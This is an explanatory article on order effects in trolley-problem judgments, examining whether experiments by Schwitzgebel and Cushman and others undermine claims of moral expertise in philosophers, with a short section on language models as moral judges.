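# Order Effects as an Argument against Moral Expertise in Philosophers and AI Judges

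## Trolley cases, moral expertise and order effects

An order effect is a systematic difference in judgments caused by the order in which the material is presented. In ethics, the best-known examples involve the trolley problem, a family of imagined cases in which a runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone saves them at the cost of one other life. People who read two such cases in one order judge them differently, on average, from people who read them in the reverse order, and this is also true of professional philosophers. Some critics conclude that philosophers' moral judgment is no better than anyone else's. Language models show order effects too, so the critics' argument, if it works, may also count against using them as moral judges.

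### Switch and Push

Most of the debate turns on two trolley cases, and Eric Schwitzgebel's *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) gives both in a standard form. In Switch, an out-of-control boxcar is rolling towards five people and will kill them if nobody intervenes. You are standing by a railway switch and can divert the boxcar onto a side track. The five will then live, but there is one person on the side track, and the boxcar will kill that person instead. In Push you have no switch to throw. What you can do is push a heavy man into the boxcar's path. His weight slows it enough to save the five, and he dies. (Many writers call this case Footbridge, because in their versions the man is standing on a bridge above the track.)

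More people accept sacrificing one person by throwing the switch than by pushing a man. In *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website, who saw the cases in random order and chose what a man in the picture should do. Averaged across countries, 81% chose the sacrifice in Switch and 51% did so in Push. The usual summary is that most people find it acceptable to throw the switch, some even find it obligatory, and most find it wrong to push the man, but about half of these visitors chose pushing. The visitors were volunteers, and the researchers estimated that a third were young, college-educated men. Acceptance of pushing also seems to have risen over recent decades. The difference between the cases is more reliable than either percentage, since more people accepted the sacrifice in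 Switch than in Push in every one of the 42 countries. Among professional philosophers, too, a majority supports throwing the switch and a smaller majority opposes pushing.

### The doctrine of the double effect

Each case trades one life for five, so anyone who treats them differently owes an explanation. The best-known candidate is the doctrine of the double effect, the principle that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than causing the same harm as a side effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who held that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence provided that the aim is to stay alive and not to kill. Traditional versions set four conditions on an act with a good and a bad effect:

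- the act is not wrong in itself;
- the agent does not intend the bad effect;
- the bad effect is not what produces the good one;
- the good is weighty enough to justify the bad.

Switch seems to pass. The five survive because the boxcar leaves their track, and the death on the side track contributes nothing to their rescue. Push fails the third condition because the man's body stops the boxcar. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, tests whether a plan uses someone by imagining that the one person vanishes just before the agent acts and asking whether the agent could still save the five. In Switch the agent could, without anyone dying, but in Push the agent could not.

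People's verdicts fit the doctrine only loosely, though. Thomson also described a variant, Loop, in which the side track curves back towards the five, and only the body of the one person on it stops the trolley from reaching them. By the vanishing test, Loop belongs with Push. Thomson nevertheless thought that the agent may turn the trolley, because an extra bit of track can hardly make a major moral difference. In Awad and colleagues' study, 72% of participants chose to turn it, which is closer to the figure for Switch than to the figure for Push. A defender of the doctrine can reply that it is unclear whether the death in Loop is intended or only foreseen. If so, the doctrine is harder to apply in the kind of case where a principle would be useful.

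Push also involves touching the victim, which is irrelevant under the doctrine. In *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman separated physical contact from using the victim as a means. They used a case called Drop, in which the agent pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor into the boxcar's path. The victim is still a means, but nobody touches him. On a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), respondents with graduate degrees, about a third of them in philosophy, gave Push an average of 5.3, Drop 4.5 and Switch 3.7. About half of the gap between Push and Switch is therefore associated with physical contact rather than with anything in the doctrine.

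*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot 1967) began the trolley literature with the driver of a runaway tram, who must choose between a track with five workmen and a track with one. Foot had once found the arguments for the doctrine conclusive, but came to prefer an account on which our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help them. The driver will injure someone either way, and so should injure as few people as possible. Thomson replied with a case called Switch, in which the driver faints and a bystander can divert the tram. A bystander who does nothing injures nobody and merely fails to save five people, so on Foot's account throwing the switch should be wrong. Thomson was confident that it is not wrong, but reversed this verdict in 2008 and argued that the bystander should leave the switch alone. People who have thought about these cases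 for decades can disagree with each other about Switch, and can change their own minds about it.

### What "moral expertise" can mean

The classic case for moral expertise is Peter Singer's *Moral Experts* (1972), a short article against the view, then common among leading philosophers, that moral experts do not exist. C. D. Broad had written that moral philosophers have "no special information not available to the general public" about right and wrong. A. J. Ayer had called it silly and presumptuous for philosophers to pose as champions of virtue. Singer explains in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism* (2015) that Ayer took this view because he held that moral judgments express attitudes and cannot be true or false, which leaves philosophers to analyse moral talk rather than add to it.

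Singer argues that a good person could simply follow society's moral code if that code were perfect and undisputed. Since it is neither, people have to think things out, which is hard. Someone who wonders whether it is right to eat meat needs facts about animal suffering, farming methods, human health and the world's food supply. They must then work out which facts matter, combine them with a basic moral position, and guard against bias from liking meat. Someone who knows moral concepts and arguments and has ample time can reasonably expect to reach "a soundly based conclusion" more often than someone with neither.

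Singer's conclusion conflates three kinds of moral expertise, though a person can have one without the others. The first is accuracy, or being right more often about whether an act is permissible. The second is greater skill in constructing and criticising arguments, for instance by noticing that a premise about killing implies that something its defender accepts is also wrong. The third is wider knowledge of the relevant facts and of the positions people have defended. Singer offers skill and knowledge as reasons to expect accuracy. They are reasons, but a person could have plenty of both and still judge cases wrongly because they started from false premises.

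Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, uses this gap to distinguish two kinds of moral expert. Strong Moral Experts reliably believe the correct moral position and draw the right conclusions from it. Weak Moral Experts know a range of positions that might be correct, and reliably work out what follows from each. Mintz-Woo thinks that philosophers are well placed to be weak experts and does not rely on their being strong ones, partly because there is no generally reliable way to find out which group of people has the true moral beliefs. For example, a weak expert can show that the doctrine of the double effect condemns Push, allows Switch and has difficulty with Loop. This does not establish whether the doctrine is true, which philosophers often judge by checking whether its implications match their verdicts on the same cases. If those verdicts are unreliable, reasoning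 skillfully from them will not make them reliable.

Others defend the stronger claim. Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, treats above-average reliability as at least an essential part of moral expertise and argues from ordinary experience that philosophers have it. Before an important moral decision, people gather information, consider similar cases, check themselves for bias and talk to others, because they expect their later judgment to be better than their first reaction. Philosophers have done more of this than most people, with better training and more demanding critics, so they should be more reliable too. The argument is appealing and shifts the burden of proof to anyone who thinks moral reflection is useless, but it assumes that philosophers' reflection removes more error than it adds. Lohmar concedes that philosophers may have their own biases, but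 doubts that these are strong enough to cancel the benefit.

Moral expertise is difficult to test directly. In *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, Rini discusses Jesper Ryberg's objection that chess players can test their intuitions by whether they win or lose, and mathematicians can test theirs by proof, but moral intuitions usually can't be tested without relying on intuition. Rini does not accept that this rules out moral expertise. But the difficulty explains the interest in order effects, which researchers can measure without first settling which verdicts are right.

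*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that "the vast majority" believe in some kind of moral expertise, but that respondents disagree about what philosophers' expertise consists in. This disagreement matters most when someone has to decide whether to defer, that is, to accept another person's verdict because that person gave it. Only greater accuracy in moral judgment justifies deferring. Knowledge of the facts is a reason to trust someone about the facts. Skill in argument is a reason to listen to someone's arguments and assess them, but not to adopt their opinion, since a skilled debater can argue well for either side.

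Lohmar requires a moral expert to be reliable enough in absolute terms, not just more reliable than average, since the average may be terrible. Lohmar also doesn't think we must defer to an expert once we have found one. We might instead treat the expert's view as one piece of evidence among others, or as a prompt to think again. Some philosophers go further and hold that a person who acts rightly only because someone else said to doesn't earn full moral credit for it.

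### Case order, consideration order and option order

In this literature, "order" can mean case order, consideration order or option order. Case order is the order in which someone judges separate cases, such as Switch and then Push, or the reverse. Consideration order is the order in which reasons or evidence for and against come up within one case. A hospital ethics committee, for example, might hear a patient's reasons for refusing treatment before or after the doctors' reasons for giving it. Option order is the order in which a question lists its possible answers, or a comparison lists its two items. For example, one questionnaire might list "permissible" above "wrong", and another might reverse them.

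Rating scales raise the same issue as lists of answers, because they can run in either direction. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a small test of this on Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model that was unusually willing to approve of sacrificing people in certain dilemmas. The model gave the same verdict when the scale was reversed, choosing high numbers when high meant "acceptable" and low numbers when low meant "acceptable".

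A judge's verdict is hard to defend if it changes when the answers swap places, since an answer's position on a list has no bearing on whether an act is wrong. It is less clear that a verdict should be unaffected by case order, because someone who has just judged Push has had reason to think about using a person as a means, and that thought may be relevant to Switch.

Order invariance is the property of giving the same judgment whatever the order. For two cases A and B, it requires that the verdict on A be the same whether A comes before or after B, and likewise for B. If v(A, AB) stands for the verdict on A when A comes first, and v(A, BA) for the verdict on A when B comes first, then an order-invariant judge satisfies

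v(A, AB) = v(A, BA) and v(B, AB) = v(B, BA).

A judge who approves of throwing the switch when Switch comes first, but condemns it after condemning Push, violates the first equation, with Switch as A. The definition does not require the same verdict on both cases, so a judge who always approves of Switch and always condemns Push is order invariant. A judge who calls everything permissible without reading it is also order invariant, because order invariance is a kind of stability and does not require the verdicts to be correct.

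Researchers can rarely observe both sides of these equations in one human subject, because a person who has read Push cannot return to the state they were in before reading it. They instead assign people to the two orders at random and compare the groups. If the difference between the groups is too large to be chance, it shows that the order changed some people's answers, but it does not identify those people. Finding no difference does not rule out an order effect, because shifts in opposite directions can cancel out.

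### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model asked for a moral verdict, score or recommendation on a case. For example, *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave models a short text in which someone witnesses an act of a certain severity and has a certain relationship to the person involved. The models then had to answer a yes-or-no question and give their reasoning. The paper distinguished questions about what is morally right from questions about what people would probably do and questions about what the model itself would decide. Only the first kind is a request for a moral verdict.

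The same model can also judge differently under different settings. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) compared quick answers with answers given after extended reasoning in five families of models. The study took the majority of three answers each time, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Extended reasoning changed the verdict in 1% to 9% of scenarios, depending on the family. Since a single changed answer might be chance, order invariance for a judge whose answers vary is best understood as giving each verdict equally often in either order.

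A language model writes its answer piece by piece, computing each piece from all the text already in the conversation, including the instructions of whoever set the model up, the user's earlier questions and the model's own earlier replies. If a user asks about Push and then about Switch, the text of Push and the model's verdict on it are part of the input when the model answers about Switch. The verdict on Switch can therefore change after Push, though it need not. Irrelevant text is part of the input too, which is why *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) includes a test that inserts a single sentence of trivia, about the weather or about cats, into a dilemma. If the user asks about Switch alone in a new conversation, with no stored memory of the old one, the model answers as if Push had never come up, so a researcher can test both orders on the same judge.

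## The argument from order effects, premise by premise

The argument against philosophers' moral expertise has five premises:

1. Philosophers' verdicts on a case vary with case order.
2. Case order has no bearing on what is right.
3. A judgment that varies with something irrelevant is to that extent unreliable.
4. Superior judges should vary less than other people.
5. Philosophers do not vary less than other people.

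Premises 1 and 5 are experimental findings, and the other three are philosophical. Premise 2 sounds obvious, since the wrongness of pushing a man in front of a boxcar can't depend on which case a questionnaire printed first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman assumed that philosophers themselves would not, on reflection, accept order as a legitimate influence on their verdicts. (Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood attack premises 2 and 3, partly on the ground that people can learn from an earlier case.)

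*Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?* (Demaree-Cotton, 2014) explains how premise 3 lets researchers detect errors without knowing the right answers. Someone who thinks it wrong to turn the trolley must also think it wrong when a person with a Scottish accent describes the same case, because the accent makes no moral difference. If case order makes no moral difference either, someone who would condemn turning the trolley after reading Push, but approve of it otherwise, is mistaken in one of the two orders, though we do not learn which.

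### Three conclusions

Critics can draw three conclusions of different strength from these premises. One is that philosophers' moral intuitions are unreliable, where an intuition is a verdict that someone reaches just by considering a case, without inferring it from other beliefs. This conclusion follows from premises 1, 2 and 3, regardless of how other people perform.

Another conclusion, that philosophers have no advantage over other people, follows from premises 4 and 5. If superior judges' verdicts vary less with order and philosophers' verdicts don't, philosophers are not superior judges. Premises 2 and 3 give the reason to expect less variation from a superior judge. Premise 1 matters too, because if nobody's verdicts varied with order, premise 5 would be true but would not be evidence against expertise.

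Philosophers could be unreliable and still judge these cases much better than everyone else. They could also have no advantage because everyone judges the cases well. A critic who concludes that philosophers are unreliable and that they have no advantage therefore has to argue for each claim separately.

The strongest conclusion is that nobody should defer to philosophers about right and wrong. It follows if philosophers are no more accurate than other people, given the further premise that only greater accuracy justifies deferring. Showing that philosophers are unreliable is not enough, because other people may be less reliable still. A doctor who misdiagnoses one patient in five is still worth listening to if the patients would do worse on their own.

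Premise 4 is the weakest of the five. Suppose 60% of philosophers give the right verdict in either order, 20% give the wrong verdict in either order, and 20% are right in one order and wrong in the other. Suppose the figures for other people are 40%, 40% and 20%, and everyone who switches is right in the same order. Both groups then show a 20-point order effect, but averaged over the two orders, philosophers are right 70% of the time and other people 50%. An equal order effect shows that philosophers are no better at resisting order, but it shows that they are no better at judging cases only if accuracy and resistance to order go together. They may usually go together, but the experiments on order don't test this.

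### From Truetemp to trolleys

The argument's recent history began outside ethics. In 2008 Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg published an experiment on Truetemp, a case by the philosopher Keith Lehrer. In his example, a man's brain has changed so that, without his knowing it, his beliefs about the temperature are always right. Lehrer thought the man does not know that it is 71 degrees in his room, even though he correctly believes it. He used the case against reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process.

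*The Stability of Philosophical Intuitions* (2019) reports that lay people in the 2008 experiment were less likely to say that the man knew the temperature if they had just read a clear case of knowledge, and more likely if they had just read a clear case of someone not knowing. Swain and colleagues concluded that an intuition this unstable was poor evidence against reliabilism. They in effect used premises 1 to 3, with lay people in place of philosophers.

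The 2019 paper reports three failed attempts to reproduce the finding, one in Polish and two in English. Larger replications since then have mostly failed too. But the form of the argument doesn't depend on Truetemp, and order effects in trolley cases have been much easier to reproduce.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made the argument about ethics in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, also in 2008. It targets moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. Sinnott-Armstrong argued from framing effects, which are changes in judgment caused by morally irrelevant differences in presentation, such as wording or order. Demaree-Cotton summarizes the argument as follows. If our moral intuitions arise in circumstances that make them unreliable, and we ought to know this, then we need to confirm them by inference before we are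 justified in holding them. Framing effects make intuitions unreliable, they occur in many circumstances, and we ought to know that they do. So in those circumstances our moral intuitions are not justified without inferential confirmation.

This argument is about everybody's intuitions. Even if it is sound, people might still justify their moral beliefs by reasoning, though much reasoning in ethics itself starts from judgments about particular cases.

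### The expertise defence

Swain and colleagues, like most of the early experimenters, tested lay people. Many philosophers responded with the expertise defence, which holds that findings about lay people's intuitions do not carry over to trained philosophers. Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, point out that its defenders have to establish two claims. The first is that training in philosophy improves people's performance at some task. The second, which does not follow from the first, is that this improvement protects them from the distortions that critics have found.

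Kirk Ludwig gave an early version of the defence in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments* (2007), arguing that a survey answer is not automatically an intuition of the kind philosophers want. By this Ludwig means a judgment that expresses only a person's grasp of the concepts involved. A survey answer may also reflect a misunderstanding of the task, a guess about what the questioner will read into it, or a lapse of attention.

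One of Ludwig's examples comes from mathematics. He predicts, without having run the survey, that most people in a New York park would say that the series 0, 1, 2, 3, ... has more members than the series 1, 3, 5, 7, ..., while most MIT undergraduates would say that the two have the same number. The undergraduates would be right, because each number in one series can be paired with exactly one number in the other, and nobody would revise mathematics because people in the park disagreed.

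So training can correct intuitions, at least in mathematics. It is harder to say whether it corrects them in ethics because, as Ryberg objected, ethics has nothing like a proof to check intuitions against.

Weinberg and Alexander, two of the three researchers behind the Truetemp experiment, joined Chad Gonnerman and Cameron Buckner in replying to the expertise defence in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (2010). They pointed out that the defence depends on an empirical claim, that philosophical training protects people from the mistakes lay people make. They looked for support for this claim in psychological research on how people become experts. They considered whether philosophers might have better-organised concepts, a command of established theories, or practical know-how in thinking about hypothetical cases, and concluded that none of these gave good reason to believe the claim.

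Defenders answered that the critics needed to provide evidence. Timothy Williamson argued in 2011 that experimental philosophers accept that training improves some skills, such as analysing texts and arguments, but have given no reason to trust philosophers' skill at thought experiments less than these other skills. Thomas Grundmann had also defended intuitions against Weinberg in 2010. Nado writes in *Philosophical expertise* that much of the debate has been about which side has the burden of proof.

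Resolving such a dispute takes evidence, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman gathered by testing philosophers. They found no level of philosophical expertise that reduced order effects on verdicts about cases, and they said this surprised them. Their results challenge the optimistic view, which they attribute to Ludwig, Grundmann and Williamson, and are the main support for premise 5. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a Daily Nous guest post by researchers who ran a later study, treats the result as confirmed, but adds that researchers have tested only a handful of irrelevant influences on moral philosophers and that the larger question is "anything but settled".

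Some philosophers now think the expertise lies in what philosophers do with intuitions. According to Egler and Ross, Nado thinks philosophers are skilled at assessing verdicts on cases and at rejecting or explaining away the bad ones, but does not think this rescues the expertise defence. Egler and Ross are more hopeful. They argue that there are several kinds of philosophical expertise, each of which might protect some philosophers from particular errors in particular kinds of work, so we should not expect a single answer for all of philosophy. This is plausible, but order effects are a difficult case for it. A philosopher would have to notice that a verdict depends on order to discount it for that reason, and that is hard for someone who has seen the cases in only one order.

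### How much error an order effect implies

According to premise 3, order makes judgment unreliable only "to that extent", and some arithmetic shows what the extent is. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one of which is right whatever the order. A share p of people give one of the answers, say "yes", when they see the cases in one order, and a share q of a similar group say "yes" in the other order. Now imagine asking every person in both orders, wiping their memory in between. Let a be the share who would go from "no" in the first order to "yes" in the second, and b the share who would go from "yes" to "no". Then

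q − p = a − b.

The share who would switch in either direction is a + b, which is at least |p − q|. Everyone who switches is right in one order and wrong in the other, so order effects alone produce an average error of at least |p − q|/2 across the two orders.

In an experiment Schwitzgebel and Cushman published in 2012, 54% of philosophers gave Push and Switch the same score on the moral scale (an equivalence rating) when Switch came first, compared with 73% when Push came first. At least 19% of these philosophers would have answered differently in the other order, so the average error from order alone is at least 9.5 percentage points.

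These figures are minimums because switches in opposite directions cancel out. The true share of switchers could be anywhere from 19% to 73%. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue in *Moral framing effects within subjects* that comparisons between separate groups alone can't accurately estimate framing effects. Their study measured how the same people responded to different framings.

But the same data contain a larger guaranteed error, which comes from disagreement among the philosophers. If it is right to rate Push and Switch the same, then 46% of the philosophers who saw Switch first were wrong, as were 27% of those who saw Push first, an average of 36.5%. If it is right to rate them differently, the errors are 54% and 73%, an average of 63.5%. Whichever answer is right, philosophers were wrong at least 36.5% of the time, nearly four times the error that order alone guarantees. If Schwitzgebel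 and Cushman had shown everyone Push first, they would have had no order effect to report, but at least 27% of the philosophers would still have been wrong.

The 36.5 points include the 9.5. If rating the cases the same is right, and as few philosophers change their answer with the order as the figures allow, the other 27 points come from philosophers who would give the wrong answer in either order. Both calculations also assume that there is a right answer, so someone who thinks there is no fact about whether Push is worse than Switch can reject both.

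On these figures, anyone who worries about the reliability of philosophers' verdicts should worry about disagreement at least as much as about order. But philosophers knew they disagreed about trolley cases long before anyone ran an experiment, and it is easy to live with disagreement by supposing that the other side is mistaken. An order effect is harder to dismiss this way, because a philosopher who learns about it has to consider that they might now hold the opposite view if they had seen the cases in the reverse order.

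### Whether effects of this size matter

Demaree-Cotton accepts that framing effects cause errors but denies that they cause enough to support Sinnott-Armstrong's conclusion. Few philosophers think that a justified belief has to come from a perfectly reliable source, since eyesight would fail that test. Demaree-Cotton thinks the important question is how likely it is that someone would have held an incompatible belief if only the framing had been different.

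Demaree-Cotton estimates how many people would give the same answer in either order from the gap between two groups who saw the cases in different orders. In a 1996 paper by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, for example, a man selling his car lies to the buyer about a manufacturing defect. Participants read versions in which the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. Of those who started with the stranger, 88% rated the lie to the friend as worse than the lie to the stranger, compared with 66% of those who started with the friend. The gap is 22 points, so by this method 78% of people would have given the same answer in either order.

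Demaree-Cotton then did the same for other experiments on moral framing that reported usable figures. Across thirty effects, an average of 80% of people would have given the same answer under either framing, ranging from 60% to 96%. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is not justified if its chance of being wrong is as high as 45%, and a 20% chance is well below that. Demaree-Cotton tentatively concluded that 80% is enough to justify a belief unless other evidence counts against it.

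The effects may also be smaller for ordinary moral questions. Trolley cases are strange and difficult, and psychologists have found that framing matters less when people have strong attitudes. It would be surprising if someone's belief that torturing a child is wrong depended on what they read a minute earlier. Philip Stratton-Lake has suggested that even in trolley cases some moral intuitions will be steady. A person whose verdict on Switch changes with order will presumably still think that a death counts against an act and that saving lives counts in its favour.

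Andow (2019), in *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, tested this suggestion against four framing effects, two of them order effects. Andow concluded that the burden of proof now lies with anyone who thinks that framing seriously distorts these intuitions. However, in the first experiment about a quarter of participants did not agree that causing a bystander's death counts against an act. Even if intuitions about what matters were stable, they would not settle how to weigh one death against five, which is what people disagree about in Push.

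Demaree-Cotton's 80% is an upper limit on how many people's judgments are stable, because the gap between groups gives only the smallest possible number of people who switch. It also measures stability, not accuracy. Up to 81% of the philosophers in the 2012 experiment would have given the same answer in either order, yet at most 63.5% of their answers were right. Whether they meet Sinnott-Armstrong's standard depends on whether Push and Switch deserve the same score, which is the question they were answering. Their average error was 36.5% if the two cases do, which is below 45%, and 63.5% if they don't. But people who switch are still right half the time, so if 20% of people switch, order accounts for only 10 percentage points of error. Demaree-Cotton's case is a good reply to Sinnott-Armstrong, who was arguing from framing effects and not from disagreement.

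An 80% chance of stability may be enough for one verdict but too little for a theory that rests on several. When a reader observed that many philosophers might be immune to order effects, Schwitzgebel replied that even a 20% chance that a view is unstable is worrying if a philosopher has to string several ideas together to reach a conclusion. If a conclusion depends on four judgments, and each has an independent 80% chance of being stable, the chance that all four are stable is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

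The same calculation applies to a single judgment open to several influences. Schwitzgebel mentioned mood and foul smells as other things that might sway a verdict. If four influences each independently swayed 20% of people, only 41% would be swayed by none of them. Demaree-Cotton had considered this possibility and replied that nobody had yet studied how several framing effects combine.

This all depends on whether order affects each of a philosopher's judgments independently. As Demaree-Cotton notes, a 20% effect might mean that order sways everyone a fifth of the time or the same fifth of people every time. In the second case, the chance that all four of a philosopher's judgments are stable is still 80%, but the philosophers who are affected can't rely on any of theirs.

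It also matters how many of the four judgments the theory's conclusion requires. The chance that all four are stable is 41%, but the chance that at least three are stable is about 82%. Schwitzgebel's reply therefore has little force against a principle supported by many separate cases, and much more against an argument that requires every one of its verdicts. The usual argument from trolley cases to the doctrine of the double effect requires two verdicts, approval of Switch and condemnation of Push. If each has an 80% chance of being stable, the chance that both are stable is 64%.

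## What happens when philosophers see the cases in a different order

Premises 1 and 5 are that philosophers' verdicts vary with case order, and that they vary no less than other people's. The evidence for both comes mainly from two experiments by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman.

### The 2012 experiment

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with academics in other fields and with people outside academia. The philosophers all had graduate degrees in philosophy, and most came from ranked departments with doctoral programmes. Cushman and Greene (2011), in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, report that there were about 280 philosophers.

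Participants rated pairs of short cases on a 7-point scale from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad". There were three types of pair:

- Double effect: one case resembles Push and the other resembles Switch.
- Action and omission: someone snatches a life vest from a drowning person, or merely fails to offer that person their own.
- Moral luck: two people behave identically, but chance makes one outcome much worse. For example, one drunk driver hits a tree and another hits a girl.

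Philosophers disagree about whether the difference within each pair matters morally. Someone who thinks it doesn't matter should give both cases the same score, whichever comes first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore counted equivalence ratings in each order. For the double effect cases they got these results:

| Group | Same score, Switch first | Same score, Push first | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
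| People outside academia | 53% | 68% | 15 points |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% | 16 points |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% | 19 points |
| Philosophers with a PhD and competence in ethics | 50% | 75% | 25 points |

The differences between these shifts could easily be due to chance. The other two types of case gave similar results. Across all three types, philosophers' order effects were slightly larger than other people's, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. (By convention, a difference is significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.) The last row of the table comes from 91 ethicists, who might be expected to have the most settled views. In a comment on *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel recalled a trend for ethicists who favoured consequentialism, the view that only outcomes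 matter, to show larger order effects than other ethicists.

Case order also seemed to affect which principles philosophers accepted. At the end of the questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using one person's death as a means to saving several people is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing one death as a side effect of saving them. Answering "worse" meant endorsing the doctrine of the double effect. Among philosophers, 62% of those who had read Switch first endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had read Push first. Non-philosophers' answers did not show this pattern, perhaps because many of them did not connect the abstract question with cases they had read much earlier.

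This result threatens a fallback defense of expertise. Cushman and Greene suggest that philosophers might have the same intuitions as everyone else but be unusually good at deciding which ones to keep. If so, their principles should correct for the order of the cases. Instead, some philosophers seem to have let the order determine their verdicts and then endorsed whichever principle fitted those verdicts.

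The effect was larger when Schwitzgebel and Cushman also took the order of a moral luck pair into account. Of the philosophers who had read both pairs in the orders that encourage different scores, 70% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% of those who had read both in the orders that encourage equal scores. For ethicists with PhDs, the figures were 62% and 29%. These gaps are remarkable for such a well-known doctrine. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman had not predicted that the order of the moral luck cases would affect people's views on double effect, so the larger gap needs replication more than the 16-point one does.

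Philosophers' views on whether luck matters morally also shifted with the order of the cases, but their views on actions and omissions did not. Schwitzgebel described the action and omission results as messy, because two of the pairs had order effects in opposite directions. He and Cushman also took a preliminary look at published papers on the trolley problem and noticed no strong relationship between the order in which a paper presents the cases and the conclusion it reaches.

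### The 2015 experiment

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tried to reproduce the order effect and then reduce it. Their design was partly a response to Regina Rini's objection that philosophers familiar with the cases should simply remember their old answers. They emailed philosophers and other academics at US universities, leaving out the departments they had contacted before. The final sample had 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Of the philosophers, 104 were professors specialising in ethics.

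Each person read Switch and one other case, in random order. Half got Push, and the rest got Drop, in which the agent uses a lever and a trapdoor instead of pushing. Schwitzgebel and Cushman deliberately kept the familiar boxcars, because a philosopher who reads one trolley case can usually guess the next and so has a good chance to prepare consistent answers.

Half of the participants were in a reflection condition, where they were instructed to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and to think about how they would respond to other versions or descriptions of the case. After reading each case, they had to wait 15 seconds before the question appeared, and could then take as long as they liked. The other half received no special instructions.

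Order affected the scores for all three cases, but it affected Switch most. On the 7-point scale, where higher scores are worse and 4 means "neither good nor bad", Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the average rating went from mildly good to very slightly bad. Push fell only from 5.5 to 5.2 when it came second, and Drop from 4.8 to 4.3. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes a pattern in which verdicts change only on normally acceptable actions, and only after a case that people condemn. The shift in Switch fits this pattern, but the small shifts in Push and Drop do not.

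As in 2012, the order of the cases affected how often respondents rated them equally. Among all respondents, 24% gave Push and Switch the same score when Switch came first, and 45% did so when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Equal scores for Push and Switch were much rarer than in the earlier experiment, which had used several versions of the cases, but the shift of 21 percentage points was about as large.

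Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no sign that reflection reduced the order effect, which defenders of expertise would want it to do. People in the reflection condition did take about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49, and they were less likely to give the two cases the same score (39% did, compared with 54% of the others). The extra thought seems to have persuaded some people that the cases differ.

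### Comparing philosophers with other people

The equivalence figures for 2015 combine philosophers with non-philosophers, so they show an order effect but do not bear directly on premise 5. That premise depends on whether the order effect is smaller in one group than in the other, a difference statisticians call an interaction between order and group.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested for it with a model of the odds of an equivalence rating, where odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. (A 60% chance has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5.) Let *order* be +1 if Switch comes first and −1 if it comes second, and let *group* be +1 for philosophers and −1 for other people. Leaving out the other variables, the model is

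log odds = a + b·order + c·group + d·order·group.

Changing the order of the cases shifts the log odds by 2(b + d) for philosophers and by 2(b − d) for other people. These order effects differ by 4d, so they are equal if d is zero. In the experiment, d did not differ significantly from zero.

How much we can learn from this depends on the test's power, which is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size if there is one. Schwitzgebel and Cushman report 95% power to detect an odds ratio of 1.23. That figure refers to d alone, and it means that the odds ratios for the two groups' order effects would differ by a factor of 1.23⁴, or about 2.3. For example, other people's equivalence ratings might rise from 35% to 60% when the order changes, while philosophers' rise only from 45% to 50%. The test would almost certainly have detected a difference that large. If philosophers' order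 effect had been half the size of other people's, the test would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting the difference.

Philosophers showed a trend towards smaller order effects (p = 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 8% of the time). Schwitzgebel and Cushman give separate figures for ethics specialists and other philosophers. Combining them suggests that about 39% of philosophers gave equal scores when Switch came first and about 53% when it came second. This shift of 14 points compares with more than 20 for the whole sample.

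The scores for Switch are a stronger test, because a 7-point rating carries more information than a count of equal scores and nearly 1,400 people rated this case. The order of the cases shifted their scores by a full point on average. If philosophers had shifted half as far as other people, the experiment would have had about a 95% chance of detecting the difference, and it detected none. In the 2012 experiment, philosophers had tended to shift more than other people. Premise 5 is well supported if it means that training in philosophy does not come close to removing order effects. Philosophers may still have a modest advantage that neither experiment was large enough to establish.

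### Ethics specialists and self-described experts

In the 2015 paper, 26% of the 99 professors who specialise in ethics and had usable scores rated the two cases the same when Switch came first, and 56% did when it came second. For the other 376 philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' shift was three times as large, but this alone does not show that studying ethics makes people's moral judgments worse.

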